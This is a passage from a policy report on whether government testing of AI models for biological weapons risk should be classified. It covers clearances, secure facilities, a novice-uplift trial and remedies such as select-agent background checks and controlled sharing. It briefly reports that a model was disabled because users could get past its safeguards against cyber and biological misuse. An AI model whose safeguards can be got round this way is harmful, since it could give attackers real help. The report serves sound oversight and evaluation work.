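CAISI lost two directors in 2026, one within days of his appointment and the other after a few months. White House officials also told the center to stop publishing its findings. It was expected to keep evaluating models internally, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which was based on a Wall Street Journal report. Senator Budd asked for publication to resume in a letter dated June 30 (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), but the center was still not publishing in November.

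In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings, while others thought the center could gain influence and money. President Trump also made the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, his AI czar. Clayton's office already sets the rules for clearances and SCIFs, so he now has a say over both AI policy and access to classified information and facilities.

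*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order that Trump signed on June 2, requires classified tests of AI models, but only of their ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to need special handling. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order sets up no equivalent process for biology.

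US officials finished the details of the voluntary AI safety tests in August. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) described them as tests of hacking ability. The administration had not published the testing framework by September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and it later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). It could have added biological tests without telling the public, but there is no sign that it did.

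### The Energy Department's nuclear tests

Classified testing of AI models for nuclear risk has been going on since April 2024, when the National Nuclear Security Administration began testing Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic put a version of Claude on a Top Secret computer system, where the agency's specialists could question it and send back their findings.

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a result of this work that its uncleared engineers could use. The agency had listed signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, in terms it could share with the company's technical staff. Anthropic then worked with the agency and its laboratories to build a classifier, a program that flags suspicious conversations. The classifier was 96 percent accurate in preliminary tests.

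The agency didn't have to recruit and clear experts for these tests, because the people who know most about nuclear weapons already work at its laboratories and hold clearances. The law also made it fairly clear where the tests belonged, because weapon design data is "born classified" and a model's correct answer could therefore be secret too. Biology has no such rule, so even an alarming answer from a model to an unclassified question about a virus is ordinarily unclassified.

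President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security reflected this difference. It directed the Energy Department to develop rapid testing for nuclear risks. For chemical and biological threats, it called for a plan for future classified evaluations and a pilot project at the department to provide the experts and facilities. There seems to be no public account of what the pilot achieved.

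Biological testing began in the open. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which anyone could read without a clearance. For its section on biology, the American testers used a public set of research questions.

### What each stage of a biological test needs

A full test for biological risk could have six stages, but most tests stop after the fourth. The table shows how the rules on clearances and secure rooms apply to each stage.

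| Stage | Who needs a clearance | Where it can happen | What can stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the threats | Anyone who sees secret reports on foreign or terrorist programs | A SCIF, if the reports come from intelligence | Threats taken from published research and past attacks |
| Writing the questions | Writers who know which secret a question is about | A secure office or SCIF | Most questions about laboratory skills and published biology |
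| Running the model | Operators, and engineers who maintain it on a classified network | A secure room with approved computers | Any run with unclassified questions |
| Grading the answers | Graders who see classified questions or answer keys | The same rooms as for writing | Grading of all unclassified questions |
| Trial with volunteers | Analysts who compare the results with intelligence | An ordinary laboratory for the trial and a SCIF for the comparison | Recruitment, training, laboratory work and statistics |
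| Laboratory confirmation | Everyone who handles a classified sample or design | A secure laboratory, also high-containment if the pathogen is dangerous | Experiments with harmless substitutes |

Intelligence is most useful for choosing which threats to test for. Suppose secret reports show that a terrorist group gave up on a project because nobody in it could master one laboratory technique. Testers would want to know whether an AI model could teach that technique. The technique may be in textbooks, but the group's failure, and therefore the reason for the test, is secret. A few cleared biologists could make such choices in several days. They would need to know current biology as well as the intelligence, so Relman's warning about experts who fall out of date applies to them too.

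Writing the questions takes more people, but most of them can work without clearances. The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and other groups published in 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology. Its creators keep the questions private without classifying them. A similar group without clearances could write questions about ten techniques, and a cleared team could look only at the scores for the one in the secret report. The writers would never learn which technique mattered. This wastes nine-tenths of their work, and it fails if the technique is too unusual for anyone to think of including it.

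NIST's AI consortium is another open route. It has a task group on chemical and biological security and accepts any organization with relevant technical skills, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium* (2026).

Running a model on classified questions depends more on computing than on biologists, because the developer has to put a copy of the model on a classified network. This is becoming easier. Microsoft installed a version of GPT-4 on an isolated Top Secret network in 2024, and a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 calls for making the most advanced models widely available to national security staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

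Current models can search the web and use online scientific tools, but a classified network normally cuts off both. A model could therefore do worse in a classified test than it would for an attacker with an ordinary internet connection. Testers can reduce the problem by copying databases and software onto the network, but they have to guess in advance which ones the model will use.

A shortage of cleared biologists would affect grading most often, because every model tested needs it. If a test produces 300 written answers and two experts each spend 15 minutes on every answer, grading takes 150 hours, or nearly four weeks' work for one person. Four graders could finish in a week, but a virologist may be a poor judge of answers about bacteria or toxins, so a small group will cover only some fields. AI models can do part of the grading if an expert writes the answer key and checks a sample.

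A model's score is also hard to interpret without a human score to compare it with. On the Virology Capabilities Test, expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions chosen to match their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 percent. If the questions had been classified, the graders and all the virologists who took the test would have needed clearances.

In laboratory confirmation, scientists check whether a model's advice or design works. They can often use a harmless microbe in an open laboratory. If they must test a secret design in the dangerous pathogen, they need one of the few sites that can both protect secrets and contain the pathogen. Most tests should never reach this stage, because an experiment that makes a weapon more feasible could create the danger the scientists meant to measure.

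### A trial with 153 novices

A written test can't show whether a model's answers would help a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, 81 percent of them undergraduates. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus was a harmless one that researchers use in gene therapy.

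The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups, one that could use the internet but not AI and one that could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that might have blocked some answers. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to use.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69 percent succeeding against 55 percent, and tended to get further through the other tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical one by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have hindered people slightly or helped them a lot. The study tested models from mid-2025, and today's are much stronger.

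A more conclusive trial would need more people. If AI doubled the completion rate from the internet group's 6.6 percent to 13.2 percent, a trial would need about 500 novices, or about 250 in each group, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. This estimate uses the standard formula, the same kind of one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used, and the usual 5 percent significance threshold.

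If every participant needed a clearance, the trial would no longer measure what it is supposed to. The participants stand in for a person with little training who might turn to an AI model for help. Few undergraduates have an employer who could sponsor them for a clearance. A group of cleared novices would probably be older and more used to following procedures than the people the trial is about, and some would have technical experience that disqualified them from the trial.

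The rules on secure rooms would also interfere with the comparison. Both of Hong's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, but participants in a SCIF would have neither YouTube nor their phones. The organizers might get permission to install a separate internet terminal, but a participant who typed a classified detail into the search box would commit a security breach.

Waiting for clearances would further reduce the number of participants. Even in an eight-week trial, 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions. A Secret clearance takes 197 days on average, long enough for many students to graduate or take another job before the first session. About 15 of 153 applications would probably be very slow. The investigations themselves would be affordable, at about $70,000 for 153 people at the Secret level and $900,000 at Top Secret.

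None of this is necessary if the tasks are harmless. Volunteers can practice a technique without knowing that a secret report mentions it. The organizers can publish the success rates, and a few cleared analysts can then compare them with what intelligence agencies know about the difficulties real attackers face. Done this way, a classified version of Hong's trial might need five cleared people instead of 153.

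### New models arrive faster than clearances

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. A biologist whose Top Secret case opened the day Opus 4 came out and took the current average of 243 days would have got her clearance on January 20, 2026, after both successors had been released. By June 2026 the company had moved on to Claude Fable 5. The 30-day window in Trump's order is about an eighth of the average wait, so an agency that lacks a particular specialist when a model arrives can't clear one in time.

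This comparison makes the problem look worse than it is for an established team, because cleared graders could test one model after another without waiting for new clearances. The wait matters when a team is first set up, needs someone with a new specialty, or loses a member.

Turnover is a particular problem in biology because the remedy for outdated expertise is to bring in working scientists for limited periods. Suppose a team has 12 posts, each person stays for three years including the wait for clearance, and replacements arrive without clearances. A 243-day wait is 22 percent of three years, so two or three of the 12 would be waiting at any given time. If each person stayed for ten years, the average would be less than one, but the team would have spent much longer away from research. An agency can avoid this trade-off by starting each replacement's clearance eight months before they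 arrive, if it knows who is coming.

Human trials are slow even without clearances. Hong's trial ended on August 22, 2025, and the paper is dated February 18, 2026. The average wait for a Secret clearance, the trial and the time until publication add up to 434 days, or more than 14 months. By then, most users would have stopped using the tested models.

### Engineers, independent evaluators and foreign institutes

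No leading AI company appears to publish the citizenship of its staff, so the number of engineers who couldn't get a clearance has to be estimated. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers who had papers accepted at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top tier working at American institutions, 37 percent earned their first degree in the United States and 38 percent in China. If the 63 percent who studied abroad were as likely to be US citizens as foreign-born STEM workers in general (54 percent), about 29 percent of this top tier would be non-citizens.

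The true share at AI companies could well be higher, because their researchers are young and many have had little time to become citizens. About two-thirds of the people who earned American doctorates in artificial intelligence in 2024 held temporary visas. Google DeepMind, which signed one of the May agreements, was founded in London, and many of its researchers work there.

A company with thousands of employees can still find enough citizens to run a classified test, but it runs into difficulty when it needs a specific person. The engineer who knows how to get the best performance out of a new model, or why a safeguard fails in one language, may be Canadian or Chinese. A cleared colleague can ask her general questions but can't show her the classified prompt that caused the failure.

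Whole organizations that independently evaluate AI models could lose access. CAISI has agreements with several, including RAND, SecureBio and METR, that give it access to private sets of test questions. RAND has run federally funded defense research centers for decades and employs many cleared people, but a small nonprofit would need a facility clearance and a secure room, and would still have to exclude its foreign staff from the classified work.

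The loss would matter because much of the best public evidence comes from such groups. Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran Hong's trial, and a senior author is also affiliated with METR. If the government took only classified tests seriously, developers would have less reason to give these groups access to unreleased models.

Foreign institutes need both the questions and the model to repeat an American experiment. Britain's AI Security Institute has an agreement with CAISI, and its cleared staff could see whatever the United States agreed to release to Britain. But *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that the institute would not get access to the two companies' new models, and that Anthropic had already declined to submit one in the previous month. Kenya and Singapore, which joined the international network of AI safety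 institutes at its start in 2024, would find it harder than Britain to see American secrets.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess biological risks, and the EU's AI Office oversees those developers. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that the assessments are hard to compare and that the office has limited information about how companies respond to worrying findings. A company could not include a classified American result in its report to the office unless the United States approved the release, so the office might have to judge a model without the most important evidence about it.

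### Should the results be secret?

The best reason to classify a biological test is so that testers can use secret intelligence. Uncleared testers know what is dangerous in theory, but not which groups are trying to make biological weapons, what equipment those groups have or where they have failed. A model that scores badly overall could still give a particular group the one piece of help it lacks, and only someone who has seen the intelligence would notice.

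Supporters can also argue that the results themselves are dangerous, since a detailed report might show which public model gives the most useful help and how to get around its safeguards. Classification protects such a report with criminal penalties and gives the government firm grounds to refuse a request for it under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that worried officials in the bird flu dispute.

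However, secret results are hard to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the classified cyber tests because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert can catch mistakes. The same criticism would apply to biological tests run the same way. Hong's trial had a plan registered in advance and published its numbers, so any reader can work out that 153 people were too few to detect even a doubling of the completion rate. In a classified trial, only cleared readers could do that calculation, and few of them would be both biologists and statisticians.

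Developers also need to act on the test results. In June a White House directive led Anthropic to disable Fable 5. Officials were concerned that users could bypass its safeguards against cyberattacks, biological weapons and other dangers, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, but few specifics were public. To repair a safeguard, engineers usually need to see the prompts that got past it and the model's answers. If those are classified, the company has to leave the repair to its cleared engineers or make a broad change that also blocks legitimate biologists.

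Dangerous results are a weaker reason to classify testing than intelligence is, because the government can keep results confidential without classifying them. CAISI already shares findings privately with developers, and an engineer on a visa can read an unclassified report under a nondisclosure agreement. The Congressional Research Service notes that CAISI's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI never provided for public transparency. Since the order to stop publishing, the public has been unable to see even CAISI's unclassified results, but the developers' engineers can still use them.

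Classification is therefore easier to justify for the choice of threats and the final comparison with intelligence, which need few people, than for the stages in between. When a classified comparison reveals a flaw, someone has to describe it in terms that uncleared engineers are allowed to read, as the nuclear specialists did for Anthropic. In biology, that person would need a clearance and enough recent laboratory experience to know which details the engineers don't need.

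## What could ease the limits, and what would be lost?

Most proposed remedies would let American scientists start classified work sooner or give them somewhere to do it. They would do little for the foreign postdocs who carry out much of the laboratory work in American biology. To include those scientists, the government would have to leave more work unclassified and protect it in other ways, such as background checks that non-citizens can pass or limits on who receives particular results. Those methods have less legal force than classification, and some would make ordinary science less open.

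### Interim clearances and one-time access

Officials can grant an interim clearance after reviewing an applicant's questionnaire and running some basic checks. Existing rules allow this, so agencies could do it more often without a new law. Doing so would shorten the wait, but only for citizens, and an interim clearance ordinarily doesn't cover SCI.

The investigation may turn up something disqualifying after a scientist has received an interim clearance. About 2 percent of applications and reinvestigations end unfavorably. If 20 biologists with the same odds all received interim clearances, the chance that adjudicators would later refuse at least one would be about one in three (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33). The risk of a leak is probably lower, because the basic checks catch some of the worst cases and most of the people adjudicators refuse would never have leaked anything. An agency might reasonably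 accept that risk for a study of vaccine supplies, but not for a report that could identify a spy in a foreign laboratory.

One-time access is only for people who already have a clearance. In an urgent case, officials can let them briefly see particular information above their level. For example, a virologist with a Secret clearance could read a single Top Secret report and give her opinion.

### A standing reserve of academic biologists

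The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology has proposed a "bench" of cleared outside experts, which would save time in a crisis because its members would already have their clearances. Universities cannot build such a reserve themselves under the sponsorship rule, so an agency would have to take the scientists on as consultants and give them enough work to justify their access.

At the rates for agencies outside the Defense Department, Top Secret investigations for 100 biologists would cost $589,000, and continuous vetting would add about $8,300 a year. People with clearances must report foreign travel and many foreign contacts, which is a nuisance for a professor who goes to several conferences abroad each year. They must also submit any writing that might draw on secret work for government review, even after they leave. Some of the best candidates would probably decline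 because of these rules.

The reserve would also need to meet regularly. Members of the Defense Intelligence Agency's old panel took years to feel like a team, so a reserve that never met would be worth much less. In a crisis, its members would still have to travel to a secure room without their foreign postdocs.

### Shared secure rooms

In September, the Department of War (2026) announced the Secure Space Network, a plan for about 50 mobile SCIFs and related computer systems. The department intends to put them on military bases and at places such as APEX Accelerators, which help small businesses sell to the government. A small biotechnology company could then avoid spending about $1 million on its own secure suite.

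The company would still need a sponsor, a facility clearance and cleared staff, as lawyers at Holland & Knight pointed out in *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors* (Burkhart, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026). It could hold a "non-possessing" facility clearance, which lets staff work with classified material elsewhere but does not let the company keep any on its own premises. The department had not made clear whether companies would have to pay to use the rooms.

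Fifty rooms would average one per state, and the department may place them near aerospace suppliers instead of biotechnology companies. The rooms would also suit only desk work. Professors at universities that ban classified work on campus might benefit too, if they have a cleared employer or work directly for an agency.

A bill in Congress, H.R. 6326, goes further by calling for a proposal to accept shared commercial facilities for every type of classified work that the Defense Department authorizes. It also calls for a study of whether trained military staff could review the construction plans for SCIFs, which might get new ones built sooner. In a shared facility, one company's staff could overhear or glimpse another company's project. Operators would need separate storage and computer accounts and a strict timetable, and a breach could stop several companies' work at once.

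### Joint programs with allies

The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia already cooperate on defense against chemical, biological and radiological weapons. A larger joint program could draw on British scientists with British clearances and on Porton Down, which does classified work and has high-containment laboratories. It could also include some people who would be ineligible for a clearance in the United States, such as a French postdoc with a British clearance, if the American and British governments agreed to share the information with her.

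Sharing classified research with another country's program would add cleared scientists and secure facilities, and the foreign scientists might catch mistakes that Americans had missed. It would do little for a California laboratory whose postdocs come from China and India. The governments would also have to negotiate what to release, and each would depend on vetting it doesn't control, as the United States did when it relied on Britain's clearance of Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union.

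### Sending out unclassified pieces of a problem

In 2005 the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and Security* recommended "high fences" around narrow areas, meaning strict security for a few well-defined secrets and few or no controls on less sensitive material. A small cleared group could apply this by keeping the secret and sending outside experts questions that don't contain it. Foreign scientists could answer them in their own laboratories.

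But several questions that are harmless on their own can reveal the secret when combined. Suppose Dr. Hale, from the earlier example, wants to know whether the mutation in the secret report could defeat a vaccine. She asks one colleague how antibodies attach to part of a viral protein, another how stable that part is, and a third which vaccines depend on it. Anyone who sees all three questions can guess the virus and the kind of mutation, and may conclude from Hale's sudden interest that an intelligence agency has found something.

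A few questions can quickly narrow the possibilities. If an outsider starts with 4,096 possible subjects and each answer rules out three-quarters of those that remain, six answers leave only one (4⁶ = 4,096).

Hale could hide the real virus by asking each question about ten viruses, nine of them decoys. But if she chose new decoys each time, the real virus would probably be the only one on every list. If she picked the nine at random from 99 other viruses, each decoy on the first list would have a 1 in 121 chance (1/11 × 1/11) of appearing on the next two. The chance that any of the nine appeared on all three lists would therefore be less than 8 percent. She would do better to keep the same ten viruses throughout, although the outside experts would still have to do ten times as much work.

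Hale could also send each question to a different expert, but the experts might discuss the questions with each other, and someone with a clearance would have to keep track of what each of them knew. Their answers would also be less useful, because an expert who doesn't know the purpose of a question can't tell Hale that she should have asked a different one.

### A background check that most foreigners can pass

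The government already vets thousands of biologists, whether or not they are American. The FBI's background check for work with select agents, called a security risk assessment, is an electronic records check, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*. The laboratory requests it, and the scientist fills in a form and supplies fingerprints.

The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) lists the records that analysts search. They include criminal and court records, immigration files, terrorist watch lists, some military and veterans' mental health records, Canadian police data and the FBI's own classified databases. Analysts are looking for a fixed set of disqualifying facts:

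- a conviction or pending indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison, or flight from justice
- unlawful drug use, which includes marijuana within the past year even where a state allows it
- a court finding of mental incapacity or a commitment to a mental institution
- a dishonorable discharge from the armed forces
- unlawful presence in the United States
- membership of a terrorist organization, or reasonable suspicion of terrorism or of acting as a foreign agent
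- citizenship of a country that the State Department lists as a sponsor of terrorism, unless the person is a permanent resident

The list of state sponsors includes Iran and North Korea but not China, India or Russia. A Chinese postdoc on a temporary visa, who could not in practice get access to Secret biodefense information, may therefore pass. Foreign parents, grants and co-authors do not by themselves disqualify an applicant. But the postdoc must be physically present in the United States with a valid visa or green card, and a work permit alone isn't enough. The FBI also automatically enrolls foreign-born applicants in a service that alerts it when their fingerprints appear in later immigration or border records.

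Few applicants fail. By July 2024 the FBI had completed 88,536 checks and found 500 people, or about 0.6 percent, whom the law barred. During 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program granted 4,210 approvals and refused 18 people. Seven were in the country unlawfully and six had serious convictions, but none was refused for coming from a state sponsor of terrorism, probably because laboratories don't put such people forward. At the end of the year, 8,902 people had approval, and universities accounted for 38 percent of approvals.

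The FBI's security risk assessment generally takes 8 to 12 weeks, according to Virginia Tech's *Select Agent and Toxins*, a guide for its researchers. A Secret clearance for a contractor takes an average of 28 weeks. The assessment has been faster in the past. The Justice Department Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005) found 628 cases more than 45 days old in November 2003, but the FBI had eliminated that backlog by June 2004. Laboratories can ask for faster handling in a public health emergency, for national security or for a short visit by a prominent researcher.

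Approval to work with select agents lasts up to three years. FTAC (2015), a federal committee that reviewed the select agent rules, recommended letting approved people move between laboratories without waiting for a new check. The program now lets someone with a current approval add another laboratory, but a scientist whose first laboratory has already ended her access may have to start again.

An agency could use a similar check for sensitive information it chose not to classify, such as the private questions in a biological test of an AI model. Foreign virologists could then write and grade questions within about three months. The agency would probably need new legal authority, because the present check is only for people who will handle select agents, own or run the laboratories, or have similar responsibilities. The agency would also learn much less about each person than it would from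 a clearance investigation. For example, a records check can't show that a foreign government is threatening someone's parents.

The National Academies' 2005 paper included a related suggestion from Dan Mote, then president of the University of Maryland. He wanted the government to clear foreign students and postdocs to use export-controlled equipment when it issued their visas or soon afterward. The wait for clearance would then overlap with the wait for a visa, and a professor wouldn't discover halfway through a project that one of her students couldn't use a machine.

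### Would stricter screening make laboratories safer?

After the FBI blamed Bruce Ivins for the anthrax letters in 2008, some officials wanted to screen pathogen researchers much more thoroughly. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) recommended keeping the existing check. Its committee of scientists, security specialists and psychologists considered drug tests, credit checks, polygraphs and psychological tests, and found that none could reliably pick out the rare person who might misuse a pathogen.

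The main reason is that when spies are rare, a polygraph test either fails many innocent people or misses most of the spies. The committee used an example from an earlier study, in which 10,000 employees take a fairly accurate test and 10 of them are spies. If examiners set the test to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail, and reducing that number to about 40 lets 8 of the spies pass. The stricter setting fails about 16 percent of innocent people. That would be about 1,420 of the 8,902 people who had select agent approval at the end of 2024, even if only one of them were dangerous.

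Wrongly rejecting people does more harm in biology than in occupations with many qualified applicants. A laboratory may be unable to replace a senior specialist, and the person it rejects stays in the same small research community with a grievance.

Psychological tests for mental illness would also miss most terrorists, because research has found that most of them are not mentally ill. Integrity tests can predict workplace theft and absenteeism, but the committee found no research linking them to the kinds of betrayal that matter for national security. The committee thought drug tests might be worth considering for people who handle the most dangerous agents, although it lacked evidence that they would reduce the threat from insiders.

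The committee also noted that the FBI had refused 192 of the 31,349 applications it had processed, and that 22 of the 58 people who appealed had succeeded. The low refusal rate could mean that the check was too lenient or that laboratories had already weeded out unsuitable people, and the committee said it couldn't tell which from the figures. But it thought the check was too rigid in one respect, because a disqualifying fact barred someone permanently, however old it was, and an appeal could correct only factual errors. The committee wanted appeals to consider the circumstances too, as clearance decisions do.

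The committee put more faith in colleagues and managers. People who attack their own workplaces usually give some sign beforehand, so it wanted laboratories to train staff to notice these signs and make it easy to report them. It described one model, an airline pilots' union committee that handles worries about a colleague confidentially and keeps no written records. A laboratory would find this hard to copy exactly, because a pilot under stress mainly needs help, while suspected theft of pathogens is a matter for the police. According to ScienceBlog's *Securing biological select agents and toxins*, the council also concluded that rules that make this research harder without making it more secure reduce security overall.

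The federal biosecurity advisory board (NSABB 2009) reached a similar view of the reliability programs for people who handle nuclear and chemical weapons material. These programs can combine clearances, medical examinations, polygraphs and constant monitoring. The board thought them a poor fit for select agents, partly because most of the agents occur in nature. Someone a laboratory turns away may still be able to find the microbe in soil or a sick animal.

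### Controlled sharing and the objections to it

Michael Imperiale and David Relman, who had served on the federal advisory board during the bird flu dispute, later argued that some biological findings are too dangerous to publish at once but don't warrant classification. Under their plan, described in the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), a standing group of scientists, security specialists and members of the public would identify such findings, ideally before anyone produced them. People who could use a finding to protect the public would receive it promptly, and everyone else would get it later.

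Relman acknowledged that controls could not stop information from spreading forever. He wanted to gain time for research that would make it less dangerous, such as work on a vaccine or a test. The authors could then publish everything. The system would be international and cover both private and government-funded research. Imperiale and Relman suggested that scientific societies could control the information, in particular the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies. They had considered the government's category of controlled unclassified information but found it inadequate, partly because it was unclear who would authorize and manage the controls.

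Philip Campbell, then editor of *Nature*, told the same National Academies committee that selective distribution was not feasible. He asked who would hold the information, who would decide who could see it and by what criteria, and how it could stay confidential once it reached a university. *Nature* had decided in 2012 not to remove key findings from papers or share those findings only with selected readers. Campbell thought that removing data or methods would prevent proper peer review and keep other scientists from repeating the work. He also worried that uncertainty about publishing would discourage young scientists from entering the field. In 2015 and 2016, *Nature* sought technical assessments of six potentially dangerous papers and rejected none of them because of the risk.

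Some of Campbell's questions have workable answers. NIH already keeps human genetic data in restricted databases, and committees decide which researchers may use it. Confidentiality is harder to guarantee. A leak from a genetic database harms the people in it, but a single leak of a dangerous method could defeat the purpose of restricting it.

Wide publication can also correct exaggerated fears. Papers on a modified mousepox virus and on botulinum toxin in the milk supply caused alarm, but some scientists later argued that both were less useful to an attacker than they had first seemed. They could make that argument because people with many kinds of expertise had read the papers.

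Controlled sharing also raises a problem under export law that Campbell didn't mention. Kimberly Strosnider and Doron Hindin, lawyers who advised the committee, explained that the rules generally exempt research that scientists publish. If scientists accept limits on who may see their results, the results can lose that exemption, and sharing them with a foreign postdoc in the next room may then count as an export. Suppose Hale makes a dangerous discovery in her own unclassified research. In many cases she could legally post it online, but might need a license to show it privately to a trusted colleague on a temporary visa. Controlled sharing could therefore exclude many of the same people as classification does, unless Congress or the export agencies made an exception for it.

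Compulsory limits on federally funded basic research would also conflict with President Reagan's 1985 directive, so the government would have to revise the directive or pass a law. The plan is easier to defend as a voluntary scheme for a few findings a year.

### Deciding when to withhold a finding

Researchers can share a dangerous finding selectively only if someone first recognizes the danger. RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats, published a procedure for identifying such findings in an October 2025 working paper, *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*. RAND needed its own rules because government policies focus on federally funded laboratory work with listed pathogens, while RAND also studies subjects such as AI in biology.

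The procedure has two forms. The lead researcher fills in the first while drafting a proposal, and says whether the project is likely to produce information that someone could misuse. She fills in the second within eight weeks of starting the project, and no later than its midpoint. At the end she repeats both, and reviewers compare the answers. Probability and impact each get a score from one to five, and a grid of the two scores places the project in one of four groups, from no risk to critical risk. Low-risk work proceeds normally. Researchers on high-risk projects may have to leave out methods or data when they publish, and the institution can stop the most dangerous projects. Its leaders make these decisions with help from an independent review group.

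RAND's staff searched the research literature, consulted colleagues and tested the questions on real projects and in a tabletop exercise. These trials show that people can use the forms, but not that they make the right decisions with them. The paper's account of al-Qaeda supports both sides of the argument over openness. The group's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, started an anthrax program after reading Western biomedical publications, and the group set up a basic laboratory. But it never carried out its planned attack, so published methods alone were evidently not enough.

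The procedure depends heavily on the researcher's first answer. If she says that her project won't produce dangerous information, she can skip the rest of the first form, which keeps paperwork light for harmless projects. But Tim Stearns, a Stanford biologist, told the National Academies committee that few members of his highly regarded department knew much about security concerns. Two specialists from Sandia said that researchers without specific information about threats tend to play down the risk. A cleared adviser could help by reading the proposals, without telling the researchers why one worried her.

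RAND's method also doesn't specify who should receive a finding that the institution withholds, a question Imperiale and Relman tried to answer. The two proposals could be combined, with each institution identifying its own dangerous findings and an outside body deciding who receives them.

### The remedies compared

The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence above. "Institutions" covers university bans on secret work and companies' need for a facility clearance. "Outside review" means the chance for independent experts to check the work.

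| Remedy | People | Time | Buildings | Institutions | Outside review | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim clearances and one-time access | Citizens only | Shortens the first wait | No help | No help | Cleared reviewers can start sooner | Access before a full investigation |
| Standing reserve | Citizens only | Members are ready in advance | No help | Helps if agencies hire members directly | More cleared reviewers | More people know secrets, and members accept limits on travel and publishing |
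| Shared SCIFs | No help | Avoids waiting for construction | Helps with desk work only | Companies still need a facility clearance | No help | Companies may learn one another's secrets |
| Joint programs with allies | Adds allies' cleared scientists | Release decisions may be slow | Adds a few foreign laboratories | Little help | Some checking by allied experts | Reliance on other countries' vetting |
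| Cleared core with unclassified questions | Includes non-citizens | Outside experts can start at once | Experts use their own laboratories | Universities can take part | Weak, because outsiders see only pieces | The pieces may reveal the secret |
| Check like the one for select agents | Most non-citizens can pass | About 8 to 12 weeks | No SCIF, but containment for live pathogens | Many universities already use it | Larger pool of reviewers | A shallow check, with no access to classified information |
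| Controlled sharing | Could include non-citizens if export rules allow | Quick once a group exists | No SCIF needed | Journals and universities must cooperate | Selected experts only | Others can't repeat the work, and one leak can defeat the purpose |
| RAND's review before publication | No citizenship rule | Adds some paperwork | No SCIF needed | Any institution can adopt it | An independent group helps decide | Relies on researchers to spot dangers, and the public loses some findings |
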